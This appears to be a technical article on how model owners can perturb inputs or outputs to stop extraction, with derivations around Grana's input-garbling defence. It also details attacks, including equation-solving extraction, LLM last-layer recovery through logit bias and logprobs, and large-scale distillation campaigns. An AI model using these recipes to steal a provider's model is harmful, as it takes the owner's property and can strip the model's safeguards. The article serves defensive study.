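# Parameter-estimation bias versus prediction accuracy in defences against model extraction

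## What does an attacker estimate, and which two errors are traded?

Model extraction, or model stealing, means reconstructing a secret machine-learning model, or its parameters, from its answers to queries. The model's owner can resist by altering those answers so that anyone who fits a model to them gets the wrong parameters, however many queries they send. Honest customers get the altered answers too, so the defence makes their predictions less accurate. Grana (2020), in *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing*, analysed this tradeoff for linear regression, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of its inputs, and logistic regression, which turns such a sum into a probability.

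In a paid prediction service, a company trains a model, keeps it on its own servers and charges for each answer. In Grana's example, an employee of a mortgage lender uploads an applicant's age, education and outstanding debt and gets back the probability that the applicant will default within a year. The lender never sees the model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that such services appeal to customers because they require no hardware or expertise. But every answer reveals something about the model.

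Attackers have several reasons to exploit that weakness. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that a customer who has rebuilt the model can stop paying for queries. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter can look for messages that will get past it, and a copy can leak information about the people in the training data. Grana adds that some customers have data too sensitive to send over a network and would rather run the model in-house.

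The largest recent cases involve language models. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers also use it legitimately to make small models out of their own large ones. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the second model can acquire the first one's abilities in areas such as cyberattack without its safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reported that by November OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. These are the companies' own counts. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based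 Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommends, among other measures, that providers subtly alter responses when they suspect distillation. That advice covers only suspects, whereas Grana's defence alters the answers of every customer.

### Solving for an undefended model

An attacker can quickly recover the parameters of an undefended linear model. Suppose the model has K inputs and returns y = α + β₁x₁ + … + β_K x_K. The attacker has K + 1 unknowns to find, the K weights and the constant α. Each answer gives one linear equation in them, so K + 1 well-chosen queries are enough. With two inputs, the query (0, 0) returns α, (1, 0) returns α + β₁, and (0, 1) returns α + β₂. Subtracting α from the last two answers gives β₁ and β₂.

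"Well-chosen" rules out redundant queries. The points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on one line, so their answers determine α and the sum β₁ + β₂ but not the two weights separately. Random queries are almost never redundant in this way.

A logistic model returns a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(α + βx)), which is not linear in α and β. The attacker can get a linear equation by taking the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equal α + βx exactly. If the service returns 0.5 at x = 0 and about 0.818 at x = 0.5, the log-odds are 0 and 1.5, so α = 0 and β = 3. With K inputs the attacker again needs K + 1 answers.

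Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic models that they had trained themselves on a range of two-class data sets. The copy (the model an attacker builds to imitate the original's answers) agreed with the original on every input they tested, and the two models' probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The attack took 41 queries on average and at most 113, which was for a mushroom data set with 112 features. At Google's minimum price in 2016, 50 cents per thousand queries, each attack would have cost less than ten cents, regardless of how much data the original was trained on. They also attacked a model in their own account on a live Amazon service. It classified handwritten digits into ten classes with 650 parameters, and the attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

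Returning only the predicted class and hiding the probability slows the attacker down but doesn't stop the attack. Tramèr and colleagues still matched their targets on more than 99% of inputs, using up to 100 times as many queries. Some services undo even this protection by offering explanations. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that would have changed the decision ("you would have got the loan with 4,000 less debt"). *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that one such explanation can be enough to recover the full parameter vector of a linear classifier, provided the service measures distance in a smooth way, such as ordinary straight-line distance. This is because the shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so one path determines both the boundary's position and its orientation.

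*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) explains why an attacker who wants a linear model benefits from querying a service. Without one, the attacker must collect noisy data from the world, and the number of observations needed grows quickly with the precision required. An undefended service gives noiseless answers, so a handful are enough, and a defence has to remove that advantage.

### Learning the parameters and imitating the predictions

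An attacker may want to learn a particular parameter of a model or to copy its predictions. Grana gives an example of the first aim, using a service that predicts whether a person will buy a product from information that includes whether they saw a targeted advertisement. A firm considering buying advertising may care very little about predictions for individuals. It wants the parameter that measures how much the advertisement changes purchases on average, so that it can work out what the advertising is worth. Distillation campaigns have the second aim, since a laboratory that trains its own model on Claude's answers wants a model that answers as Claude does and doesn't need Claude's individual weights.

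A copy of an undefended linear model that is right on every possible input also has the right weights, so accurate prediction and accurate parameter estimation are the same goal. The two goals differ when some combinations of inputs never occur. Suppose a service has two inputs that are always equal among real customers. The weights (1, 2) and (3, 0) then give every customer the same answer, so an imitator can use either, but a firm that wants to know what the second input does would be badly misled by the wrong pair.

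The gap is wider in neural networks because different parameters can produce identical behaviour on all inputs. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. Researchers therefore try to recover a network's parameters only up to changes that preserve its behaviour. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) does this, and scores label agreement separately from parameter accuracy. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) also separates the two, because agreement alone does not establish parameter recovery. It also warns that exact recovery of a deep network is not an ordinary linear regression problem, even with numerical outputs. The method of solving K + 1 equations applies only to simple models.

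Grana's defence is designed to protect the model's parameters. Grana makes no direct claim about an attacker who trains, say, a neural network only to reproduce the model's answers.

### Least squares, and where it settles

The running example is a service whose secret model is y = 3x, with one input x that has mean 0 and variance 1 across queries. Without a defence, two answers are enough for an attacker to find the slope. If the service adds random noise to each answer, queries at x = −1, 0 and 1 might return −3.2, 0.1 and 2.9. No straight line passes through all three points, so the attacker needs a rule for choosing a line.

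The usual rule is least squares, which picks the line a + bx that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the answers and the line. Here its slope is 3.05. Statisticians call such a rule an estimator, and judge it by imagining that the attacker repeats the whole attack many times with fresh queries. The estimator's bias is the average of those estimates minus the true value, and its variance measures how widely they scatter around their average. The expected squared error of an estimate is the square of the bias plus the variance.

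More queries reduce the variance of the attacker's estimate but not its bias. Suppose the answers scatter around a line with a standard deviation of 1. After n queries, the least-squares slope has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and roughly two thirds of estimates fall within that distance of the line's slope. The table compares a service whose answers scatter around the true line, 3x, with one whose answers scatter around 3.6x.

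| Queries | Two thirds of estimates, answers around 3x | Two thirds of estimates, answers around 3.6x |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 to 3.1 | 3.5 to 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.99 to 3.01 | 3.59 to 3.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.999 to 3.001 | 3.599 to 3.601 |

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true parameter as the data grow. Least squares is consistent for the secret slope in the middle column but not in the right-hand column. There it converges just as fast, but to 3.6, so after a million queries the attacker has a precise estimate of the wrong value. It correctly estimates the slope of the answers, but that is no longer the slope of the secret model.

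Bias and inconsistency are related, but one can occur without the other. An attacker who multiplied every least-squares slope by n/(n + 1) would have a biased estimator at any finite n. If the true slope were 3, the estimates would average 2.7 at n = 9. The bias shrinks to zero as n grows, so the estimator is still consistent and the bias gives the defender no lasting protection. For protection "however many queries", only the bias that remains in the limit matters.

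### The estimation error and the prediction error

Grana measures the trade-off with two quantities, both defined relative to the owner's true, undefended model f with parameters θ. Customers and attackers query a defended version of f that includes a perturbation. In Grana's design, a garbling function g perturbs the input x before it reaches the model, so the customer receives f(g(x)).

The estimation error, D, concerns the attacker. Write h for the attacker's estimator, the rule that turns a set of queries X and answers Ŷ into an estimate of θ. Then

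D = plim h(X, Ŷ) − θ,

where plim, the probability limit, is the value that the estimate closes in on as the number of queries grows without bound: for any margin one cares to name, the chance of missing that value by more than the margin shrinks to zero. For the right-hand column of the table D = 3.6 − 3 = 0.6. D can be negative, and with several parameters there is one for each. A defender wants it far from zero.

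The prediction error, σ², concerns everybody else:

σ² = E[(f(x) − f(g(x)))²],

the average squared difference between what the undefended model would have answered and what the defended service does answer. If the service drops the random scatter and simply returns 3.6x, each answer is off by 0.6x. The average of x² is 1, so σ² = 0.36. (In statistics σ² usually denotes a variance. Here it also counts errors that push the same way every time.) The average runs over inputs, and the inputs that matter for the quality of the service are those that honest customers send. An attacker is free to send quite different ones.

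σ² compares the service's answers with the undefended model's, not with real outcomes. The mortgage service may judge borrowers poorly and still have zero prediction error, as long as it returns exactly what the undefended model would have returned. Accuracy against the model and accuracy against real outcomes can even move in opposite directions. If the true relationship were 3.6x and the owner's 3x were a bad fit, a service that returned 3.6x would have σ² = 0.36 and would serve its customers better than before. In general an owner trusts the model and treats any departure from it as a loss, so σ² is a reasonable measure of the loss as the owner sees it. Wang and colleagues use the same benchmark. Their "utility loss" is the average difference between the undefended function's answers and the perturbed ones, under whatever measure of difference suits honest users. With squared differences,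 it amounts to σ².

The same caution applies to D, because the true parameter in its definition is the owner's. A firm that extracts the advertising coefficient perfectly learns the owner's estimate of advertising's effect, and how close that is to the real effect depends on how well the owner estimated it.

D also depends on h, because it measures how far one particular estimator is from the truth when applied to one particular service. Grana computes it for an attacker who runs ordinary least squares on the queries and answers and accepts the result. Against the service that returns 3.6x, that attacker has D = 0.6. Another attacker who gets the same answers but knows that the slope is 20% too steep can divide by 1.2 and have D = 0. Grana concedes that an attacker who knew D could correct for it. A large D therefore shows that a given estimation method fails, but not whether the answers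 still contain the information a better-informed method would need.

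## Why does random noise on the answers not bias the attacker's estimate?

The simplest way to alter a service's answers is to add a random number to each one. Suppose these numbers have mean zero and variance U, and the service draws each of them independently of the others and of the customer's input. Honest customers then face a prediction error σ² of exactly U. But an attacker who fits a line by least squares still converges to the true slope, so the noise makes the answers less accurate while leaving the estimation error D at zero. Grana perturbs the inputs instead, partly because anyone can learn the parameters of a service with zero-mean output noise by querying it enough times.

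### Least squares on noisy answers

Write each answer as ŷᵢ = α + βxᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the noise. The least-squares slope from n queries is

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)ŷᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average query. Now substitute the expression for ŷᵢ. The α part vanishes, because the deviations xᵢ − x̄ add up to zero, and the βxᵢ part comes to exactly β. That leaves

b = β + Σ(xᵢ − x̄)eᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

The last term is the attacker's whole error. Each eᵢ has mean zero whatever the queries are, so b is unbiased at any n. Its variance is U/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², or about U/(n Var x), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that b misses β by more than a margin m is at most that variance divided by m². This bound also goes to zero for any m > 0, so b is consistent.

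In the running example, the secret model is y = 3x and Var x = 1. If U = 0.72, the same value as under Grana's input garbling at the setting in the next section, the standard error of the slope is 0.085 at 100 queries and 0.0085 at 10,000. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 7,200 queries, or $3.60 at Google's 2016 minimum price. An honest customer who asks once typically gets an answer off by about 0.85. Doubling U doubles the attacker's bill for the same precision, but it also doubles σ² for everyone else.

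The attacker also has some control over Var x. If the service accepts inputs from −10 to 10, sending half the queries to each end makes Var x = 100, and 100 queries then give as precise an estimate as 10,000 queries with Var x = 1. The owner can refuse extreme inputs, but this would also turn away customers whose inputs are unusual.

The proof requires the noise to be unrelated to the input. In general, the least-squares slope converges to β + Cov(x, e)/Var x, where Cov(x, e) is the covariance between the input and the perturbation. If the service ignores x when it draws the noise, the covariance is zero however large the noise is. The perturbation biases the slope permanently only if it is correlated with x, which econometricians call endogeneity. A constant c added to every answer is uncorrelated with x, so it permanently shifts the intercept by c but leaves the slope unchanged, and it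 adds c² to the mean squared error.

### Averaging repeated answers

An attacker can also remove the noise without fitting a line, by sending the same query many times and averaging the answers. In the running example, the average answer to 7,200 copies of the query x = 1 is within about 0.01 of 3. Averaging recovers the undefended model's answer at any chosen point, so it works for any type of model.

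With a logistic model, the attacker should average the probabilities first and then take the log-odds. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, so the service has to clip any noisy answer outside that range, which introduces bias. If the true probability is 0.02 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, raising every negative answer to zero lifts the average to about 0.05. The attacker can mostly avoid this bias by querying where the probability is near one half.

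The owner can stop the attacker from averaging out the noise over repeated queries by reusing the same noise whenever a query comes back. The attacker can instead send x = 1, 1.001, 1.002 and so on. Each query gets a new noise draw, and the regression formula applies as before. Reusing the noise gives lasting protection only when there are few distinct inputs. If a model's only input is whether a person saw an advertisement, the attacker gets two draws, and the estimated effect of the advertisement keeps a random error with variance 2U. If age and income are also inputs, each combination gets a new draw and averaging works again.

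### Privacy level and utility loss

Wang and colleagues define two general measures for comparing such defences. The utility loss, which equals σ² when ℓ below is squared error, is for a defence M over n queries

uₙ(M) = E[(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(Xᵢ), Ỹᵢ)],

where f(Xᵢ) is the undefended answer and Ỹᵢ the one that the service returns. With squared error, independent noise has a utility loss of U and a constant c has a utility loss of c².

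The privacy level measures how badly the attacker does:

PLₙ(M) = inf over attacks, sup over f in F, of E[‖f̂ₙ − f‖²].

Here f̂ₙ is the copy the attacker builds from n answers, F is a set of functions that the secret model might be, and the squared double bars denote the average squared gap between two functions' answers. An attack consists of a way of choosing queries and a learning algorithm. The "sup" gives an attack's largest error over the functions in F, and the "inf" gives the smallest such worst-case error over all attacks. The guarantee is about worst cases, so a particular model may be easier to steal than the privacy level suggests.

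The privacy level measures the error in the copy's answers, whereas D measures the error in its parameters. In the running example x has mean 0 and variance 1, so a copy a + bx of the model α + βx has an average squared gap of (a − α)² + (b − β)². Independent noise leaves a gap of about 2U/n, or 0.0144 at 100 queries, split evenly between intercept and slope. Adding a constant 0.85 to every answer leaves a gap of 0.72, all of it in the intercept, however many queries the attacker makes. The constant is therefore much the better defence against an attacker who wants to imitate the model's answers. But a firm that wants to know the effect of an advertisement needs only the slope, which it would get exactly from two queries.

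Most of Wang and colleagues' theory concerns curves of unknown shape. In one result, the attacker uses nearest neighbours, which predicts the answer at a point by averaging the answers to the k closest queries. The secret function has d inputs and can't change faster than some fixed rate. The table gives the privacy level, ignoring constant factors, provided U does not shrink too fast as n grows.

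| Defence | Privacy level against nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| None | at most n^(−2/d) |
| Independent noise of variance U | (U/n)^(2/(d+2)) |
| Constant of size √U | U |
| Any defence with utility loss U | at most U |

With independent noise, the attacker can average over more neighbours to cancel the noise, but the extra neighbours are further away, where the function has a different value. With the best number of neighbours, the estimate still gets more accurate as the number of queries n grows, though more slowly than for a line. A hundred times as many queries cut the squared error by a factor of about 22 with one input and by less than 5 with four. If the defence instead adds a constant to every answer, every neighbour is wrong by the same amount, so averaging doesn't reduce that error. No defence can beat the constant's rate here.

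The owner may not know which algorithm the attacker will use. For functions with smoothness s, where larger s means smoother, Wang and colleagues prove that independent noise gives a privacy level of order (U/n)^(2s/(2s+d)) against the best possible algorithm. With s = 1 this is the nearest-neighbour rate, so a more sophisticated algorithm wouldn't improve on it. They also show that carefully chosen query points do no better than random ones. As s grows, the rate approaches U/n, which is the rate for fitting a straight line.

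Independent noise as large as the noise in real-world measurements only puts the attacker in the same position as someone collecting their own data. The number of observations needed grows in the same way for both.

### Correlated noise

The owner can make averaging less effective by correlating the noise on different answers. In Wang and colleagues' long-range version, the correlation between the noise on two answers k places apart falls off roughly as k^(−κ), with κ between 0 and 1. Errors then tend to persist over long runs of answers, so the average of n errors has a variance of order U·n^(−κ) instead of U/n. Wang and colleagues prove that the privacy level is the rate for independent noise plus a term of that order. As κ approaches zero, the correlation hardly fades and the noise behaves increasingly like a constant.

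When an attacker sends random queries to a linear model, noise that is correlated from one answer to the next adds error to the estimated intercept. A run of answers that are all too high includes both large and small x, so it raises the fitted line without tilting it. The slope is therefore no harder to learn than under independent noise.

To slow the attacker's estimation of the slope, the owner has to correlate the noise between neighbouring values of x. Wang and colleagues point out that this is possible when an attacker submits all the queries in one batch, because the service can sort them by x before adding the noise. If an attacker sends queries one at a time and wants immediate answers, the service has to add noise in order of arrival. The next table shows the standard errors in the running example when U = 0.72 and the noise on two answers k places apart has correlation 1/√(1 +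 k). In the last column, the batch's queries are spread evenly over the range of x.

| Queries | Slope, independent noise | Intercept, noise correlated in order of arrival | Slope, noise correlated in order of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.085 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.0085 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00085 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

With a hundred times as many queries, the attacker's estimate becomes about three times as precise, compared with ten times under independent noise, but the errors in the last two columns still shrink to zero. In any one batch, the sorted noise tilts the line slightly up or down with equal chance. The tilt fades as the batch grows because the batch contains more nearly independent stretches of noise. The slope still converges to 3, so D = 0. The tilt would be permanent only if the perturbation stayed the same function of x as the number of queries grew.

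Wang and colleagues simulated these defences on a quadratic function. The attacker fitted polynomials to between 20 and 500 answers, and the utility loss was 0.25, about as large as the signal. Without a defence, the attacker recovered the function after 20 queries. Independent noise added little protection. Correlated noise protected the function better, but much less than a constant perturbation or one tailored to polynomial fitting.

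### Rounding

Rounding perturbs a service's answers without any randomness. The same query always has the same error, so repeating it doesn't reduce the error. But the error changes from one input to the next, and over a wide enough spread of queries it is almost uncorrelated with x. If the running example's service rounds to whole numbers, the prediction error is about 0.08, and for normally distributed queries the least-squares slope still converges to almost exactly 3.

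Very coarse rounding does bias the attacker's estimated slope. If the service rounds to the nearest ten, most answers become 0 and the estimate settles near 2. The prediction error is 6.6, compared with a variance of 9 in the undefended answers, so the rounding destroys most of the service's value.

An attacker can also exploit the lack of randomness in rounding. Rounded to whole numbers, 3x jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/6 and from 1 to 2 at x = 1/2. The attacker can find each jump by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it, and 20 queries narrow the interval by a factor of about a million. The jumps are 1/3 apart and the unrounded answer rises by 1 between them, so the slope is 3.

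In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on models that return a probability for each of several classes. Rounding to four or five decimal places, which one commercial service already did, had no effect on their equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it remained far more accurate than an attack that used only the predicted classes. Results for decision trees were mixed. The attack on them uses the exact probability to tell branches apart, and rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined it for several trees. *ES Attack* (2020) found a similar pattern when the attacker wanted only to imitate a neural network. Rounding to two decimals made no real difference, and rounding to one weakened the attack without stopping it.

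### The last layer of production language models

Linear algebra can also recover one part of a large language model. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, for how likely it is to come next. It computes these logits in its last step by multiplying an internal list of h numbers by a weight matrix W with one row per token. The vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens, while h is a few thousand. All the lists of logits the model can produce therefore lie in an h-dimensional space, so once an attacker has h linearly independent lists, every further list is a linear combination of them.

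Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this to attack OpenAI's models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The attacker collects lists of logits for random prompts until new lists stop adding dimensions, and the number of dimensions is h. A standard matrix factorisation of the collected lists then gives W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

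OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens, with the logarithms of their probabilities (logprobs), but its logit bias feature let customers add a bonus to the logits of tokens they chose. With a large bonus, an attacker could push any four tokens into the top five alongside the token that was normally most likely, then use the differences in logprobs to work out their logits relative to that token. The attacker could repeat this, four tokens at a time, for the whole vocabulary.

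The attack recovered the whole last layer of the ada and babbage models for under $20. The models' values of h were 1,024 and 2,048, and the typical error in a weight was below 7 × 10⁻⁴, compared with about 2 × 10⁻² for random weights in tests on open models. Carlini and colleagues also found h for gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering one version's full matrix would cost under $2,000. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer, because the earlier layers are not linear.

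Carlini and colleagues also tested how well noise protects the layer. Rounding an open model's weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4 made no meaningful difference to how easily they found h. They then added normally distributed noise to the logits, keeping it fixed for each prompt so that repeating a prompt wouldn't help. More noise makes extraction harder and the answers less useful. They write that enough noise would prevent the attack, which is true for a given number of queries. But each new prompt brings a new draw of noise, so an attacker with more prompts can still average it away if the noise is independent and equally large for every token.

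A structured perturbation did produce a lasting error in the attacker's estimate of the model's size, though not of its original weights. Carlini and colleagues widened GPT-2's last matrix from 768 columns to 1,024 and fed random numbers into the extra ones, keeping their effect on the predictions very small. Because the extra directions were the same in every answer, an attacker counting dimensions got 1,024.

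According to the blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combine logit bias with logprobs, which makes the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack did not work on its models.

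Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024) independently found the same weakness and estimated that h for gpt-3.5-turbo was about 4,096. They noticed that OpenAI's interface sometimes gave different answers to the same query, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on different hardware. They handled this by sorting the answers by copy, using the gap between two tokens' logprobs to identify which copy had replied. They estimated that four copies would raise the cost of mapping a model's output space from $512 to $2,724.

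Finlayson and colleagues also doubted that hiding logprobs would be enough. An attacker can still infer logits by changing the logit biases and seeing which token the model picks, and once somebody has mapped the output space, anyone can reuse the map to do this with fewer queries. Removing logit bias would work, but customers use it to block unwanted words and steer text. Finlayson and colleagues would rather leave the interfaces open, because the output space is a signature that lets customers notice when a provider has quietly changed the model.

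Many providers still return logprobs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, and got logprobs from 164 of the 710 that responded, or 23%. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, showed that 20 logprobs from a single call are enough to identify the number format a model uses to compute its logits. Each logprob is a logit minus a constant that all the tokens share, so they searched for a constant that, when added to all 20, gives numbers that a given format can represent. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers and GPT-4o used 16-bit ones.

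## How does altering the input before prediction bias the estimate?

Noise that is uncorrelated with the customer's input averages out, so a lasting error in the estimated slope requires a perturbation correlated with the input. Grana creates one by passing the input through the garbling function g before prediction.

### The linear case, line by line

For a linear model with one input that averages zero, the garbling function is

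g(x) = x + γ(x + λε),

where the service draws ε afresh for each query from a standard normal distribution. The garbling strength γ sets how far the function stretches the input, and the noise scale λ sets how much randomness it adds. With γ = 0.2 and λ = 1, the service replaces x = 1 with 1.2 + 0.2ε, which lies between 1.0 and 1.4 about two thirds of the time.

Putting g(x) into the model gives the served answer:

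α + βg(x)
= α + βx + βγx + βγλε
= α + (1 + γ)βx + βγλε.

The last line is a straight line in x plus noise that is independent of x. Least squares copes with such noise and converges to the slope of the line, which is now (1 + γ)β. The attacker's limiting error is therefore

D = (1 + γ)β − β = βγ.

This is the first part of Grana's Proposition 1. In the running example, the secret model is y = 3x and the served answer is 3.6x + 0.6ε, so the attacker's slope estimate settles at 3.6 and D = 0.6. The estimated intercept is still correct.

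D doesn't depend on which queries the attacker sends. Averaging the answers to ten thousand queries at x = 1 gives 3.6, and sending only extreme values gives the same estimate with fewer queries. D doesn't depend on the noise scale λ either. λ only controls how widely the answers scatter around the wrong line, and an attacker who knows λ can use that scatter to recover β.

Because D is proportional to β, the defence hides the size of a weight better than its sign or whether it is zero. With γ = 0.2, every weight looks 20% too large. A firm that wants to know what an advertisement is worth would overvalue it by a fifth, but it would correctly learn that the advertisement increases purchases. To reverse the sign of a weight, the owner needs γ below −1, which means feeding the model an input with the opposite sign. If the model ignores an input, β = 0 and D = 0, so the attacker learns that the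 input has no effect.

### The same bias as endogeneity

The derivation above treats the attacker as someone who fits the right line to the wrong service. An econometrician would more likely start from the secret model and ask what is wrong with the error term. Write the answer as α + βx + u. Then

u = βγ(x + λε),
Cov(x, u) = βγ Var(x) + βγλ Cov(x, ε) = βγ Var(x),

since ε is independent of x. Least squares converges to β + Cov(x, u)/Var(x), which is β + βγ as before. In the running example, the undefended answer at x = 2 is 6 and the served answer averages 7.2, so u averages 1.2. At x = −2 it averages −1.2. The error grows in step with the input, and least squares credits that growth to the slope.

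Endogeneity, a correlation between a regressor and the error term, is normally unwanted, but Grana's defender creates it on purpose. It biases estimates in the same way that a regression of wages on years of schooling overstates the value of schooling if abler people stay in school longer, because ability is in the error term and is correlated with schooling.

Both accounts are correct because they measure the error from different lines. Measured from the service's line, 3.6x, the error is 0.6ε, which is unrelated to x, so the attacker's estimator is consistent for the defended service. Measured from the secret line, 3x, the error is u, which is correlated with x, so the estimator is inconsistent for the undefended model. The attacker sees only x and the answers, and can't tell from them which line is the secret one, because an ordinary service with a true slope of 3.6 and output noise of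 variance 0.36 would produce data with the same distribution. Checking the residuals doesn't help, since least squares always makes them uncorrelated with x.

The stretch causes the bias, and random error in the input would not be enough to cause it. If g(x) were x + λε, the served answer would be α + βx + βλε, which only adds noise to the answers, and the slope would converge to 3. Noisy measurements flatten a regression line when the analyst sees the noisy input and the outcome depends on the true one. In that case, if the noise had the same variance as the input, the estimated slope would halve, to 1.5. Here the attacker instead knows x exactly, and the model works from the noisy version. Statisticians call this Berkson error, and it does not bias the slope of a line.

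### Why the perturbation should average zero

Grana assumes that x averages zero, so the perturbation γ(x + λε) averages zero as well, and the garbling leaves the average prediction where it was. Few real inputs average zero. Suppose that mortgage applicants average 40 years of age with a standard deviation of 10, and that γ = 0.2. Applied as it stands, the function adds 8 years to the average applicant and turns a 50-year-old into a 60-year-old, before any noise. The owner can avoid this by stretching ages around their average m:

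g(x) = x + γ(x − m + λε).

With centring, an age of 50 becomes 52 and an age of 30 becomes 28. Ignoring the noise, the typical alteration falls from 8.2 years to 2, while the bias in the slope is βγ with or without centring. Centring also shifts the attacker's estimate of the intercept by −βγm, so the owner hides a second parameter without altering the input any further. The owner should set m to the average among honest customers.

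### How soon the attacker reaches the wrong answer

Grana's Proposition 2 gives the expected squared error for an attacker who has a limited number of queries. For a given set of queries, the squared bias plus the variance comes to

(βγ)² + (βγλ)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

The first term stays the same as queries accumulate, while the second shrinks. If the queries are random draws from a normal distribution with variance 1, the second term averages (βγλ)²/(n − 3). With the running values, the first term and the numerator of the second are both 0.36, so after 100 queries the expected squared error is 0.36 + 0.36/97, or about 0.364. The next table compares this with adding independent noise to the answers, with the variance set so that honest customers get the same prediction error of 0.72.

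| Queries | Squared error of the slope, garbled inputs | Squared error of the slope, noise on answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.364 | 0.0074 |
| 10,000 | 0.36004 | 0.00007 |

At four queries the two defences are equally good. After that, garbling is better and the gap keeps widening. An attacker who chooses the queries well can almost immediately reduce the error to little more than its permanent part, which comes from the bias. Two queries, at −10 and 10, bring the expected squared error down to 0.362. The garbling noise therefore delays the attacker very little, and nearly all the protection comes from the bias.

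### Is this different from perturbing the output?

Any input garbling is equivalent to an output perturbation, since f(g(x)) equals f(x) plus the difference f(g(x)) − f(x). In the running example, the owner could give the customer identical answers by leaving x alone, computing 3x, and then adding 0.6(x + ε). With one input and a linear model, the reverse is also true, because any change to the answer matches some change to x. The bias is the same whether the owner changes the input or makes the equivalent change to the output.

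Correlated output perturbations also predate Grana's paper. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018), which Grana cites, proposed Reverse Sigmoid, a method that alters a classifier's probabilities by an amount that depends on those probabilities and can grow with the model's confidence. Against an attacker with 19,200 queries, it could cut the copy's agreement with the original by more than 20% on every data set tested. The service's accuracy held up well because the defence tends to leave the predicted class unchanged when one class dominates. Reverse Sigmoid was designed to degrade the copy's behaviour, and Grana's newer contribution is to calculate the error in the parameters.

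Altering the inputs has practical advantages when the model has several of them. Suppose the weights are 1 and 2. A rule that uses only the model's output and increases it by 20% gives the attacker estimates of 1.2 and 2.4, which still show that the second input counts twice as much as the first. If the owner instead alters each input with its own strength γᵢ, the estimate of each weight βᵢ is off by βᵢγᵢ. Strengths of 0.5 and 0 give estimates of 1.5 and 2, so the ratio between the weights is wrong too. Altering the inputs also can't produce an impossible output, because the model still returns its true output for some input. A logistic model's probabilities, for example, stay between 0 and 1 without clipping.

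Adding mean-zero noise to the input of a non-linear model can bias the average prediction, whereas adding it to the output does not. Suppose the logistic service with α = 0 and β = 3, which returns 0.818 at x = 0.5, adds standard normal noise to x before predicting, without any stretching. The curve flattens towards 1, so upward errors in the probability are smaller than downward ones, and an attacker who repeats x = 0.5 and averages the probabilities gets about 0.67. That implies a slope of about 1.4 instead of 3. The attacker can recover the true slope by converting each answer to log-odds before averaging, since the log-odds are linear in the noise. If the noise were added to the probabilities, the attacker would need to average before converting, so the attacker needs some idea of where the noise enters. Deep networks have no such simple conversion.

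### Other ways of altering the input

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Information Laundering for Model Privacy*, studied altering both ends at once. In their framework the service randomly replaces the customer's input X with X̃, runs the model to get Ỹ, and randomly replaces that with the final answer Y. They choose the two replacement rules to minimise

(distance between served and true answers) + b₁ I(X; X̃) + b₂ I(Y; Ỹ).

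The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and the constants b₁ and b₂ are the weights the owner gives to secrecy at the input and the output. When the service alters only inputs, the best rule for a deterministic model draws the replacement from a fixed distribution, adjusted to favour inputs for which the model gives the same answer as for the original. The best rule for altering only outputs has nearly the same formula.

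For a one-input linear model, no other input gets the same answer as x, so a rule of this kind amounts to answering some queries truthfully and others as if a random customer had asked. In the running example, if one answer in five is to a random customer's query, the slope converges to 2.4. This error is the same size as Grana's but in the opposite direction, and the prediction error is 3.6, five times Grana's. Wang and colleagues have a different objective from Grana. They limit the information that passes through the service and do not calculate the value an attacker's estimate converges to. They leave open how their constraint affects the attacker's rate of learning for particular models, and whether altering inputs matters more than altering outputs.

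A defence that mixes queries turns out to be a close relative of Grana's. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey, describes a method that takes several queries and replaces each with a point on the line between two of them. If the service gives the customer's own query a weight of 0.8 and another query x′ a weight of 0.2, the model receives

0.8x + 0.2x′ = x − 0.2(x − x′).

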